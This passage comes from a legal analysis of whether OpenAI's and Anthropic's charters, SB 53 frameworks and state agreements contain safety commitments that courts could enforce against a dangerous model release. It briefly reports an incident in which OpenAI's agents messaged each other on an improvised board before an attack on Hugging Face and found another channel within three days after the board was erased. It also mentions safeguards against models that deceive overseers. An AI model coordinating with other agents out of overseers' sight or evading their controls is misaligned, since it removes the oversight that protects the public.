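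SB 53's penalty provision does not authorize a judge to halt a release. The attorney general could instead sue under California's unfair competition law, which lets courts forbid unlawful business practices, and argue that breaking SB 53 is one. It is untested whether a judge would accept this argument and order a company to withhold a model.

A developer can also change its framework. A company that no longer wanted to halt at a threshold could remove the requirement before reaching it. SB 53 requires a developer that makes a material change to publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

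### OpenAI's two frameworks

On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework, its document for SB 53. The company said then that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, including for internal practices that go beyond the law. Not For Private Gain compared the two frameworks and called the new one "watered-down".

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
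|---|---|---|
| Critical capabilities | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No such instruction |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covers significant ones | Mostly covers models deployed externally |
| Outside testers | OpenAI will use them if it thinks a deployment warrants this and they are available | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Safety Advisory Group | Assesses capabilities and safeguards | Does not give it this responsibility |

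The difference over outside testers is smaller than the critics suggest, because the older promise already depended on OpenAI's view of what a deployment warranted. The other differences matter more. The document OpenAI wrote for SB 53 omits the duty to halt and much of the coverage of internal use, even though the break-in at Hugging Face involved models that OpenAI had not released. The law requires a developer's framework to address catastrophic risks from internal use, so the attorney general could challenge a document that covers them too thinly.

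He could also argue that the Preparedness Framework counts under SB 53, because it too is a published set of procedures for managing catastrophic risk. OpenAI would answer that it has identified a different document for that purpose. A simpler claim might be that OpenAI had misled the public. SB 53 separately prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so OpenAI would risk violating it by saying that it halts at Critical if it does not.

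Anthropic has done much the same. According to its policy, it handles SB 53's requirements in separate compliance frameworks. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode AI, that Anthropic was the first company to create a weaker framework of this kind, with no binding rules for internal deployments. The law may have encouraged this, because a developer that can be fined for breaking promises in one document but not another has a reason to put its ambitious promises in the document that carries no fines.

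### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, before it had a Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. Fortune reported that month that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by not applying the misalignment safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. These protect against a model that pursues harmful aims of its own, for instance by deceiving its overseers.

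OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It considered the safeguards necessary only for a model that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. Based on its tests and its internal experts' findings, it had concluded that this model lacked that autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

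For High cyber capability, the framework requires safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". The critics have the better reading of this requirement, because it does not mention autonomy, which appears only in the neighboring description of the risk. But an appendix allows OpenAI to satisfy the requirement by showing that a model cannot act autonomously, so OpenAI may have complied even if it misread the main table. Compliance would then depend on whether its tests were good enough. OpenAI relied on indirect tests, and a judge would need expert help to assess them.

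No enforcement action appears to have followed. In September Not For Private Gain still wrote only that "some have claimed" a violation, and Bonta's November lawsuit concerns OpenAI's later conduct in developing and testing models. The dispute involved a requirement in a published table and a model that anyone could buy. Outsiders would find it harder even to notice a dispute over an unreleased model.

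### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit listed the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

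The accord would make the most difference at companies whose charters contain the least about safety authority. Anthropic's board already has a safety and risk committee, and OpenAI's nonprofit has the Safety and Security Committee. The charter of SpaceX, which owns xAI, gives no body authority over safety, so a board committee there would be new. But a board can normally create or abolish a committee by resolution, and Elon Musk can replace SpaceX's directors. The accord would not legally protect the committee's members if he disliked their recommendations.

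An outside auditor could be more useful, because an auditor can discover that a company is not doing what it claims. But an audit's usefulness depends on the standard it applies. An auditor who checked Anthropic against version 3.0 of its policy could report that the company had published its Risk Reports on time, but would have no pause commitment to check. A voluntary accord also does not oblige a company to act on a bad report, although a listed company that concealed one from investors could still face legal trouble.

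Trump said at the signing that he would name someone to oversee the accord. Gizmodo reported that on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". An official with the president's attention can pressure companies, especially those that want government contracts, but Clayton's appointment did not turn their promises into law.

Amodei, one of the signatories, now wants legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Mathur reports that his proposal would require risk assessments before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally, and would let regulators block training, internal use or commercial release if they judged the risk unacceptable. These rules would cover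 the internal work that the charters and agreements leave most uncertain.

Critics have reason to read any resulting bill closely. According to thezvi, Calvin objected that an earlier draft bill, which Anthropic had shared with Congress, would override significant parts of state law and set an "enormously high bar" for the federal government to block a model. If such a bill passed, developers might no longer have to answer to California under SB 53, and the federal power to block a model, which would replace that accountability, might be too hard to use.

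## Who could take a breach to court, and what could the court order?

California's attorney general is the person most likely to take OpenAI to court over its safety commitments. He supervises the nonprofit that controls the company, and he has already sued both over the Hugging Face attack. No charity controls Anthropic, so enforcing its public benefit in court is mainly up to stockholders, and winning would often lower their own returns. People injured by a dangerous model can sue over the injury, but they cannot enforce either company's mission.

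### What a stockholder needs in order to sue

Under Section 367 of the Delaware Code, shareholders can sue to enforce a PBC's balancing duty only if they together own at least 2% of the company's shares on the day they file. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

OpenAI has not listed its shares, so its stockholders need the full 2% to sue. In May 2026, The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* gave the company's value as $852 billion, which makes 2% worth $17.04 billion. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, the minimum would be $28 billion. Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation each own far more than 2%, and smaller investors could combine their holdings. But an investor with billions of dollars in OpenAI has little reason to sue its directors for caring too much about returns. The minimum also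 protects a cautious board, because investors who think the directors care too little about returns must meet it too.

For a large listed company, the $2 million alternative is a tiny stake. Anthropic was worth more than $2 trillion when its shares began trading, so a 2% stake would have cost over $40 billion, while $2 million was about a millionth of the company. At the opening price of $111.50, $2 million would have bought roughly 18,000 shares, which a small pension fund or a well-funded advocacy group could afford. OpenAI's minimum stake will fall from billions of dollars to $2 million on the day it lists.

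An advocacy group would have to buy shares before a reckless release to sue over it, though. Most claims that directors have breached their duties belong to the company, and a stockholder brings them on its behalf in a derivative suit. Delaware requires the plaintiff in such a suit to have owned shares when the directors made the decision.

Plaintiffs who meet the minimum would still have to overcome section 365(b), which protects informed and disinterested decisions unless no sensible person would approve them. Under section 365(c), owning stock does not by itself make a director "interested" unless it would do so at an ordinary company. For example, an Anthropic founder who votes for a profitable release normally gains in the same way as every other stockholder and so has no conflict.

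### The first ruling on the balancing duty

Delaware has allowed PBCs since 2013, but case law on their directors' duties remains scarce, according to the law firm Weil. In the leading decision, *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (July 2026), Vice Chancellor Cook of the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit against directors of MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students.

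MPower needed cash quickly to meet the terms of its loans. Two lenders offered $20 million at $2.25 a share, which would raise their combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. The previous funding round, in 2021, had valued the shares at $15.50. Holders of more than half the stock objected and asked for a vote, but a committee of three independent directors approved the deal without one. Stockholders with nearly 30% of the shares sued, arguing mainly that the committee had not looked hard enough for a better offer.

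The plaintiffs lost because of section 365(b). They had conceded that the committee members were independent and that they had no facts showing gross negligence. They also complained only about the price, which concerns one of the three interests that directors must balance. Cook held that plaintiffs who claim a PBC's directors were uninformed must allege facts about all three interests. When these plaintiffs later argued that the committee had done no balancing, he replied that they could have demanded the company's records before suing and had chosen not to.

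Greco and Guarnera, two Delaware lawyers, conclude in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) that section 365(b) works as a statutory version of the business judgment rule, under which courts leave honest and informed decisions alone. They advise boards to record in their minutes how they considered each of the three interests. A board that follows this advice will be harder to sue, even if the discussion did not affect its decision.

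The ruling would make it difficult to sue over a dangerous release. Suppose Anthropic's directors read an evaluation finding that a model gives amateurs modest help with pathogens, discuss it for two hours and approve the release. They were informed and probably had no conflict of interest, so the plaintiff would have to argue that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved it. Cook treated that phrase as a test for waste, which occurs only when a company gets "nothing whatsoever for what it gave". Releasing a model that earns revenue would almost never count as waste, however dangerous the model was to strangers.

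A court might read the phrase more broadly in a safety case. The plaintiffs in MPower's case complained about money, so a test comparing what the company gave with what it received made sense. No sensible person would approve a release that would probably kill thousands of people, even if it were profitable. But no court appears to have decided a claim that a PBC's directors gave its public benefit too little weight.

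### Is a breach of the mission-only clause a balancing claim?

Suppose OpenAI's board minutes show that the directors released a model because a three-month delay would have cost $2 billion, a loss the mission-only clause forbids them to consider. A stockholder with 0.1% of the company sues. Section 367 bars her suit if it is an action "to enforce the balancing requirement", because she owns too little. But she may need only a single share if her suit is an ordinary claim that the directors violated the certificate.

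OpenAI could argue that the clause governs how directors weigh the same interests listed in section 365, so a complaint that they weighed the wrong one is still a balancing claim. The history of section 367 supports this argument. An older version, Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), covered only derivative suits. The present version covers "any individual, derivative or any other type of action", which suggests that legislators did not want plaintiffs to avoid the minimum by relabeling their claims. The clause also appears in Article III of the certificate, titled "Public Benefit".

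The stockholder could answer that the clause forbids the balancing that section 365 requires, so a suit to enforce the clause is not a suit to enforce the duty to balance. The legislature widened the kinds of action that the minimum covers, but each must still seek to enforce that duty. The California memorandum also ties the clause to section 141(a), which is outside the part of the statute on PBCs.

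The stockholder seems to have the better argument about the minimum holding, but section 365(b) could be a bigger problem for her. It protects any decision "implicating" the balancing duty, a wider phrase, and a model release affects all three interests. On that reading, informed directors without a conflict could consider the $2 billion and still satisfy their fiduciary duties. She could reply that the section covers only fiduciary duties and does not excuse directors from obeying the certificate. A judge might well agree, because otherwise directors could ignore the clause whenever they were well informed. No court has ruled on this.

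She would also have to prove what the directors considered, and board minutes are rarely as candid as the ones in this example. Lawsuits can uncover better evidence. In Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, the parties' exchange of documents turned up private notes that Greg Brockman, now the company's president, wrote in 2017. According to the court's order in FindLaw's *Musk v. Altman*, he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" But plaintiffs normally get such documents only after their claim survives a motion to dismiss, and the MPower plaintiffs never reached that stage.

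### The Foundation and the trust as plaintiffs

The OpenAI Foundation has more ways to sue OpenAI Group than anyone else. It owns 26% of the shares, so it meets the 2% minimum. As the holder of the Class N stock, it can enforce its consent rights. It also has a contract with the company on the safety committee's approval right. If the company released a model without the approval the contract requires, the Foundation could ask a court to order the company to withdraw the model until the committee had decided.

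Such a suit is unlikely, because nine of the Foundation's eleven directors would be voting to sue a company that they also run.

The other two, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, might be able to sue without them. According to FindLaw's text of the order in Musk's case, California law lets some people besides the attorney general enforce a charitable trust. In *Holt*, a 1964 case, the state's supreme court allowed suits by people with a special interest in the charity, such as trustees. It reasoned that people who manage a charity are few and unlikely to harass it with lawsuits. Directors of a nonprofit fit that description. OpenAI would probably answer that Delaware law governs disputes inside a Delaware nonprofit. A director who sued nine colleagues would also probably lose much of his influence over them. But the possibility of a suit gives the two independent directors a little more leverage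 than their votes alone.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is in a much weaker position. Its single Class T share is far less than 2% of the company and, without economic rights, is very unlikely to have a market value of $2 million. The trust therefore cannot bring a balancing claim alone, although the statute would let it join with stockholders who own enough. It could more easily sue to protect its own rights, for example if the company refused to seat a director the trust had elected. That lawsuit would determine who sits on the board, but the board would still make the decision about the model.

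### The attorneys general

Either attorney general can enforce a charity's purpose without owning shares or showing personal harm. Both can sue the Foundation's directors for neglecting the mission, although an honest misjudgement would be hard to challenge, as it is at a company.

The California memorandum gives the state a second kind of claim, for breach of the agreement itself. The usefulness of that claim varies by paragraph, because some paragraphs contain promises and others statements of fact. Paragraph 9 is mostly a promise, since it says the company and the Foundation "will enter" a contract on the approval right. If they never signed one, a judge could order the Foundation to do everything in its power to get it signed.

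Paragraph 8 states as a fact that the company's certificate "contains" the mission-only clause. That statement would still be true if the company's directors ignored the clause and released a model to protect sales. The attorney general would therefore have to argue either that paragraph 8 implies a promise to obey the clause, or that the Foundation's directors breached their own duties by letting the company ignore it. The second argument is more promising, but it is indirect and would fail if the Foundation's directors had acted reasonably when they learned of the breach. A sentence in the memorandum promising that the Foundation would enforce the clause would have avoided the problem.

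The company did not sign the agreement, and a parent does not normally bind its subsidiaries by signing for itself. A judge enforcing the agreement would therefore probably direct an order at the Foundation, which would have to make the company comply. California could argue that a few paragraphs bind the company too, because they make promises in the name of "OpenAI", which the memorandum defines as the nonprofit "together with its subsidiaries". One of these is a promise to keep reducing risks to teenagers.

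The memorandum sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, so California does not have to argue about whether its courts have power over a Delaware nonprofit. This clause does not cover a stockholder's claim that directors violated the certificate, which would normally go to Delaware's Court of Chancery. If one release led to both kinds of suit, the two courts could disagree about the same safety decision.

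The memorandum specifies no penalty or other remedy for breach. Because it is an agreement, not a court order, breaking it is not contempt of court. California would first have to sue and win a court order, and only a breach of that order could lead to contempt. If the promises had been made in a consent judgment, which settles a case with a judge's approval, they would have been enforceable as a court order from the start.

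Bonta's November suit against the Foundation and the company is the main enforcement step so far. He filed it in the San Francisco court that the memorandum names, but his claims of public nuisance and unfair competition do not depend on the memorandum. Paragraph 28 of the memorandum reserves all his rights, so he can still use other laws.

These claims apply directly to the company, even though it never signed the memorandum, and they don't require California to prove what directors were thinking. OpenAI's governance promises could still be evidence, since the Associated Press reports that the complaint calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged harm to users, and those suits don't depend on the company's governance documents either.

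Delaware's attorney general has not publicly taken OpenAI to court over the 2025 conditions. If she did, she would probably sue over the directors' duties to the nonprofit and use the conditions as evidence.

### Musk's suit and who may enforce a charitable mission

Musk donated about $38 million to OpenAI between 2016 and 2020. He sued in August 2024, claiming that he had given the money on condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and open-source its technology. He argued that these conditions made his gifts a charitable trust, and that OpenAI's leaders had broken its terms by building a business. OpenAI replied that a donor has no standing to enforce such a trust.

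Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, of the federal court in Oakland, rejected that argument in January 2026. She held that the attorney general, a fellow trustee, a person with a special interest, or the settlor (the person who created the trust) can enforce a charitable trust. She relied partly on a 2005 case in which a California court let a donor sue UCLA for failing to fill a medical chair on the terms of his foundation's gift. Musk had given through intermediaries that legally owned the money, but she decided this did not remove his standing, because otherwise donors could seldom enforce gifts made in this common way.

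The ruling covers only donors who can show that their money was for something specific, because a gift for a charity's general purposes does not create a trust. Gonzalez Rogers thought that the purpose could be broad, such as medical research at a hospital, but whether Musk had attached his two conditions was a disputed fact for trial. Someone who gave OpenAI $100 through a website would probably have no claim. People who never gave anything have none, even though the mission is to benefit all of humanity. The *Holt* court wanted to protect charities from suits by the general public. Section 365(b) similarly protects the directors of a Delaware PBC by providing that they owe no duty to people merely because those people have an interest in the public benefit.

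Musk took two claims against OpenAI, Sam Altman and Brockman to trial, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, along with a claim that Microsoft had helped with the breach. After a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to decide unanimously that he had sued too late. They never got past the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The verdict was only advisory, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains, but the judge accepted it the same day. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

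Musk had three years to bring the trust claim and two to bring the unjust enrichment claim. The case therefore depended on whether he knew, or should have known, about the alleged wrongs before August 2021 for the first claim and August 2022 for the second. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives November 2021 as the cutoff for the claim against Microsoft. Musk testified that he had begun to suspect a swindle in 2017, and Altman had sent him the terms of the new commercial subsidiary in 2018. Musk argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he didn't understand how much until 2023.

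Gradual change makes a mission harder to enforce. OpenAI created a subsidiary with capped profits in 2019, took larger investments from Microsoft over the next four years, and recapitalized in 2025. A donor who sued at the first step would have had little harm to show, but waiting for clear harm risked missing the deadline to sue. A safety commitment could weaken in the same way, through shorter tests and smaller teams.

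Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, but the court does not appear to have ruled on such an appeal. (xAI's appeal to that court is a separate case about trade secrets.) For now, the January order is the fullest statement by a court on who can enforce OpenAI's mission. It is a federal judge's reading of California law, so California's courts can disagree with it.

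### What a court could order

The remedies for a decision under the balancing duty depend on what the directors did wrong. Many certificates of incorporation include a clause, which section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation law permits, that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty or bad faith.

| What the directors did | Declaration or injunction | Damages from directors |
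|---|---|---|
| Made an informed, disinterested decision that a sensible person could approve | No | No |
| Had no conflict but were grossly uninformed | Possible | No, if the certificate has the usual clause |
| Had a conflict of interest | Possible | Possible |

The first row gives complete protection because section 365(b) treats the directors as having met their duties, so there is no breach for a court to remedy. Cook pointed out that this also defeats a claim that outsiders helped with a breach. An investor who pressed a PBC's directors to hurry a release would therefore be safe from that claim if the directors were protected. In the second row, section 365(c) provides that, without a conflict of interest, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith for this purpose unless the certificate says otherwise. A company that wanted its directors to face damages for ignoring safety could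 write that into its certificate.

Damages are a poor remedy for a dangerous release. In a derivative suit, the money goes to the company to make up for what it lost. If OpenAI earned $2 billion by releasing a model three months early and the harm fell on strangers, the company might have lost nothing. An order to give up the profits is a better remedy because it removes the reason to release early, and Bonta's suit asks for one. Musk's choice of remedy shows how a private plaintiff's interests can differ from a charity's. In an April court filing, OpenAI (2026) said that he first sought more than $100 billion from the nonprofit for himself and switched to other remedies shortly before trial.

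Musk also asked the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's leadership and to unwind the restructuring, but after the verdict the court did not need to consider either request. Courts seldom remove directors. Delaware's Court of Chancery can do so after a felony conviction or a judgment that a director was disloyal, but getting either would take far too long to affect a release.

A declaration is a ruling on what the law or a document requires. It would be most useful before a crisis, to settle whether the safety committee's powers cover training or what counts as a safety issue. Companies usually obey declarations because an injunction can follow. But a court will normally decide only a real dispute between parties who have standing. The Foundation and OpenAI Group have shown no sign of disagreeing about either question.

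Of these remedies, only an injunction could directly stop a release. To get one before trial, a plaintiff must normally show that she is likely to win and that waiting would cause harm that money cannot repair. Such harm should be fairly easy to show if a model could help someone start an epidemic. Musk failed to show that he was likely to win when he tried to block the restructuring. In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers called the question of whether a trust existed "a toss-up" and refused an injunction, as Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports. An even chance of winning was not enough, although the possible harm was large. She also said that if the donations had created a trust, the balance of fairness "would certainly tip toward plaintiffs", according to Fortune (2025).

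She offered a faster trial, but OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, almost seven months before the verdict. The MPower plaintiffs were also too slow. They sued more than four months after the directors approved the financing, and the court refused to speed up the case and took almost a year to dismiss it. A frontier model can go from final testing to millions of users in a few weeks. Judges can act within days when a breach is clear, and a court could order a company to withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. If the company had already published the model's weights, the files that let anyone run it, an order would come too late.

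Even a successful injunction might only delay a release. If OpenAI's directors had broken the mission-only clause by considering lost sales, a court would most naturally set aside their decision and order them to decide again without considering money. They could approve the same model the next day. If the company had released a model without the safety committee's approval, the court could order the company to wait for that approval, which the committee might then give.

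Bonta's suit could produce a more lasting order, because he wants the court to change how OpenAI develops and tests models. The order could cover experiments on unreleased models, where the safety committee's authority is in doubt. The judge would have to specify what OpenAI must do, such as cutting test systems off from the internet or keeping monitors running, and someone would have to check that OpenAI complied. If the order only required OpenAI to test safely, OpenAI and the state would be left to argue after the next incident about what that meant.

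## Does any of these texts contain a trigger a court could apply?

No certificate or state agreement at these companies obliges anyone to hold back a model because it is dangerous. OpenAI's mission-only clause comes closest. A court could find a breach of it from board minutes, but the breach would depend on the directors' reasons, not on how dangerous the model was. Nearly all the triggers in these documents that a court could apply concern corporate events, such as a share issue or an unfilled board seat.

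### One release under six kinds of text

Suppose a company's testers report on Monday that a new model broke into well-defended networks without human help in eight of ten trials. The chief executive accepts that this puts the model at the highest danger level in the company's own safety framework. Adequate safeguards would take three months to build. On Thursday the board reads the report, discusses it for two hours and approves the release, and the model goes on sale on Friday.

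These facts favor a plaintiff because the company has already conceded that the model is dangerous and that the safeguards are not ready, both of which it would normally contest. The table applies the five questions to each text.

| Text | Is there a condition? | Must a named party act? | Is the act specified? | Who could sue? | What could a court usefully order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's benefit clause | No | Directors must weigh the benefit | No | Stockholders with 2% or $2 million of shares | Very little, if the board was informed |
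| The Long-Term Benefit Trust's powers | None tied to a model | No | Yes, electing and removing directors | The trust, over its own rights | Seating a director |
| OpenAI's mission-only clause | Yes, a safety or security issue | Yes, the board | Only how to decide, not what | The Foundation, and probably other stockholders | A fresh decision |
| The safety committee's halt power | No | No | Yes, halting a release | California, against the Foundation | Waiting for the committee, if the company bypassed it |
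| OpenAI's notice and deadline conditions | Yes | Yes | Yes | California | Compliance |
| Charters with no safety clause | No | No | No | Stockholders, under ordinary duties | Nothing tied to safety |

If the company is Anthropic, a pension fund with $2 million of shares could sue. It would argue that selling a model with the highest danger rating on the company's own scale is not developing AI "responsibly". But the certificate does not refer to that scale, and Anthropic's safety framework no longer contains a commitment to pause, so the fund might not be able to show that the company had broken even its own policy. A judge would also be reluctant to enforce as a requirement what Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents as a permission. The suit would fail once the directors showed that they had read the report and had no conflict of interest. The fund would have a stronger case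 if executives had kept the report from the board, because the directors could not then claim to have been informed.

The trustees could respond to the release by removing the three directors they control, but nobody could force them to. They might not know about the release in advance. Fried and Reiter found that the certificate in force before Anthropic's share offering gave the trustees a right to five days' notice of certain major transactions, but that right probably doesn't cover the release.

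The trust would have a much better case if the company retaliated. Suppose the trustees replaced their three directors, and the company then added four seats for the founders to fill. Under the certificate that Fried and Reiter read, the company could not change the size of the board without the trust's consent, unless the trust elected at least half of any new directors. If the public company's certificate keeps that rule, a judge could find a breach by counting seats. The court's order would restore the old board but would not take the model off sale.

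If the company is OpenAI, the case over the halt power depends on what the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) did that week. If the company never asked for the committee's approval, the Foundation could sue on its contract, assuming the contract requires approval for releases. If the committee read the report and let the release go ahead, the committee broke no specific rule, because the memorandum gives it authority without specifying when it must act. California's attorney general would have to argue that the members neglected their general duty to the mission, and they would answer that they honestly thought the release was good for humanity. He would have a stronger claim that they were careless if they had never met, but he still could not cite a sentence requiring them to meet.

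Releasing a model at the top of the company's own danger scale would break none of the notice and deadline conditions. The memorandum with the California Attorney General requires the Foundation to give him 21 days' notice before it agrees to move the company's headquarters out of the state, but it doesn't require any notice before such a release.

A stockholder of SpaceX, Alphabet, Meta or Microsoft would have to argue that the danger threatens the company. She could claim that the directors exposed it to lawsuits and regulation to increase one quarter's sales. Judges generally defer to an informed board on such tradeoffs, and she would have no safety language in the charter to cite in response.

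Monday's report would be more useful under laws that apply to every company. The California Attorney General's November complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company tested "models it knew to be dangerous" and that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable". A signed test report would be strong evidence of both points about Friday's release. The state could bring the same claims against a developer whose charter never mentions safety, so the difference between the best and worst of these charters may matter little to a plaintiff who has this report.

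### The strongest case: minutes that give revenue as a reason

The mission-only clause is more useful to a plaintiff than the other texts. Under the certificate, as quoted by Fried and Reiter, OpenAI's board "must solely consider the Mission" on safety and security issues. "Must" creates an obligation, and the clause names the board as the party bound by it. After Monday's report, nobody could seriously deny that the release was a safety issue. The clause also makes one requirement clear, that the directors leave stockholders' financial interests out of the decision.

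Suppose Thursday's minutes read, "Management estimates that a three-month delay would cost $2 billion. In view of this, the board approves the release." A judge could find a breach by comparing the minutes with the certificate, without having to understand the model, choose between experts or decide how much risk is too much. This is about as close as any of the safety provisions come to the dividend clause with a $50 million floor, which a judge could also apply just by comparing two documents.

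Another sentence in the certificate may strengthen the claim. It says that directors "comply with their fiduciary duties by complying" with the rule, and that neither they nor the company's officers are liable for following it or helping others to follow it. The sentence is clearly meant to protect a cautious board from angry investors. But a plaintiff could argue that if directors satisfy their duties on safety issues by considering only the mission, directors who considered revenue did not satisfy them. On that reading, the general protection that Delaware gives to informed decisions by a PBC's board should not cover them. OpenAI could reply that the sentence describes one way of complying and does not exclude others. That reply is logically fair, but it would give the word "must" very little effect.

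Other words in the same paragraph help OpenAI. The rule begins by stating that the board must follow it "having considered the appropriate balance" of the factors in the previous paragraph. This suggests that the drafters saw the rule as the result of balancing they had already done, which supports treating a suit over the rule as a balancing claim. Small stockholders cannot bring such a claim while OpenAI is unlisted.

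It is also unclear how much revenue must influence a decision to break the clause. Taken literally, "may not consider" means that directors would break it if management showed them the $2 billion figure on a single slide, even if they then voted to delay the model. No judge would want to penalize them for that cautious choice, so a court would probably ask whether revenue had affected the result. That test is sensible, but it gives every board a defense, because directors whose minutes list revenue alongside two better reasons could say that those reasons would have been enough.

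### Why the directors would usually have an answer

Most boards would not write such minutes, and would seldom need to, because directors can nearly always find a mission-related reason to release a model.

Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have already published their belief that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed", the Los Angeles Times reports. They compared building safeguards for AI to improving roads and enforcing seat-belt laws, which made cars safer without keeping people from driving. A director who accepts this could vote for Friday's release on the ground that network defenders need the model as soon as attackers do.

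Competition is another reason. Fried and Reiter point out that rivals have caught up with OpenAI or may have passed it, so the public benefits less if OpenAI holds back its own work. Engineers might also take an abandoned project to another company or start their own company. The directors could conclude that a three-month delay would leave the world with an equally dangerous model from a less careful developer.

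Greg Brockman's remarks to staff about revenue suggest that even the $2 billion can be presented as a mission reason. A lawyer who knew the clause could rewrite the minutes to read, "A three-month delay would cost $2 billion that we would otherwise spend on safety research and wider access." The figure and the decision would be the same, but the sentence would now describe an effect on the mission. After one successful lawsuit, every board would have a lawyer who knew how to do this.

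A plaintiff could call the new reason a pretext, and sometimes she would be right, but she would need the directors' private messages or a witness from the meeting to prove it. General evidence about the company would not be enough. The Los Angeles Times, for instance, quotes Bonta as blaming the Hugging Face attack on an "internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety". That is close to what the clause forbids, but a company can have such a culture without any board vote that mentions money.

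The larger difficulty is that the mission does not determine an outcome. Fried and Reiter recount that during the attempt to dismiss Altman in 2023, OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die, and one of them replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". The director may well have been right, but then the same mission can justify both risking the whole company for safety and, three years later, selling the most dangerous model it has ever built. A judge could not tell from the text which of these to order.

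Whether directors breach the clause depends on what they considered, not on whether the model crossed the danger threshold. Suppose the minutes mention the $2 billion but the testers had found the model harmless. If the release was still a safety decision because it had gone to the SSC for review, the directors are in breach, because they considered something the clause forbids. Now suppose the testers reported the worst possible result. If the minutes contain only sincere mission reasons, the directors are not in breach. A court could therefore apply the clause to directors who record a forbidden consideration through carelessness or unusual candor, but the clause is not a trigger for stopping dangerous models.

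It may still do some good in the boardroom. A director can object when a sales forecast appears in a safety discussion, and managers who want to move fast have to explain how speed would help humanity. Without financial arguments, some of their proposals would be much less convincing.

### Courts could more easily enforce conditions about governance

The people who drafted these documents knew how to write a trigger, and Anthropic's trust gained its board seats through one. According to Fried and Reiter, the certificate gave the trust a second director in May 2026 or when the company had raised $5 billion, whichever came first, and a third in May 2027 or at $6 billion. The company raised the money long before those dates. If it had refused to seat the third director, a judge could have settled the dispute from its fundraising records alone. The same certificate let a private agreement among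 investors require the votes of 61% of the directors for some board decisions, so four of the seven directors (57%) could not approve them by themselves.

OpenAI's documents have similar provisions, such as the Foundation's warrant, its veto over new Class N stock and the one-year deadline for a second nonprofit-only director.

The notice period is the most exact of all. Under paragraph 20 of the memorandum with the California Attorney General, a notice that reaches his office after 5 p.m., or on a weekend or holiday, counts as filed on the next business day. Suppose the Foundation gives notice of a merger at 5:30 p.m. on Friday 4 December 2026 and consents to the merger on Saturday 26 December. That is 22 days after the Friday, but the notice counts as filed on Monday 7 December, so the Foundation has waited only 19 days and has broken the agreement. The memorandum does not, however, state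 any test result that would require the SSC to meet.

Some governance conditions are less clear. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but its board determines who counts as independent. The memorandum calls for "robust" governance guidelines, which could mean almost anything. The duty to notify California of changes to the committee's authority applies only to "material" changes. A judge could apply all of these conditions, but the parties could argue over how.

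The SSC's approval right is a partial exception, because it connects a governance decision to a particular model. If the unpublished contract forbids the company to release a model without the committee's approval, a court could enforce it by checking whether the committee gave that approval, without assessing the model's danger. That could make the approval right the most enforceable safety provision in any of these documents, although it too cannot stop a model once the committee has approved it.

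This pattern has ordinary explanations. Lawyers have long written notice periods and consent rights, and can copy wording that courts have already interpreted. The attorneys general supervise charities, so they concentrated on who controls the charity's assets. Nobody had a measure of dangerous capability that both sides would have trusted for ten years. OpenAI also had an interest in avoiding a clause that could take its best product off the market, though the text does not show whether anyone proposed one.

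The governance conditions help safety indirectly by making it harder for the company to remove the bodies that could stop a release, but they cannot make those bodies effective. *OpenAI Report Card* grades OpenAI as having met "the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". A court can enforce a requirement to fill a seat by a date, but it would have no comparable way to ensure that the person appointed is willing to refuse a release.

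### Should the committee have a rule or a free hand?

The best reason for letting the SSC use its own judgment is that nobody can list every danger in advance. OpenAI's agents were exchanging messages on an improvised board for weeks before the Hugging Face attack. Not For Private Gain recounts that after the company erased the board in early July, the agents found another way to communicate within three days. A rule drafted in 2025 around OpenAI's danger thresholds would not have covered agents that talk to each other. If someone had told a committee with broad authority about the messages, it could have demanded an explanation.

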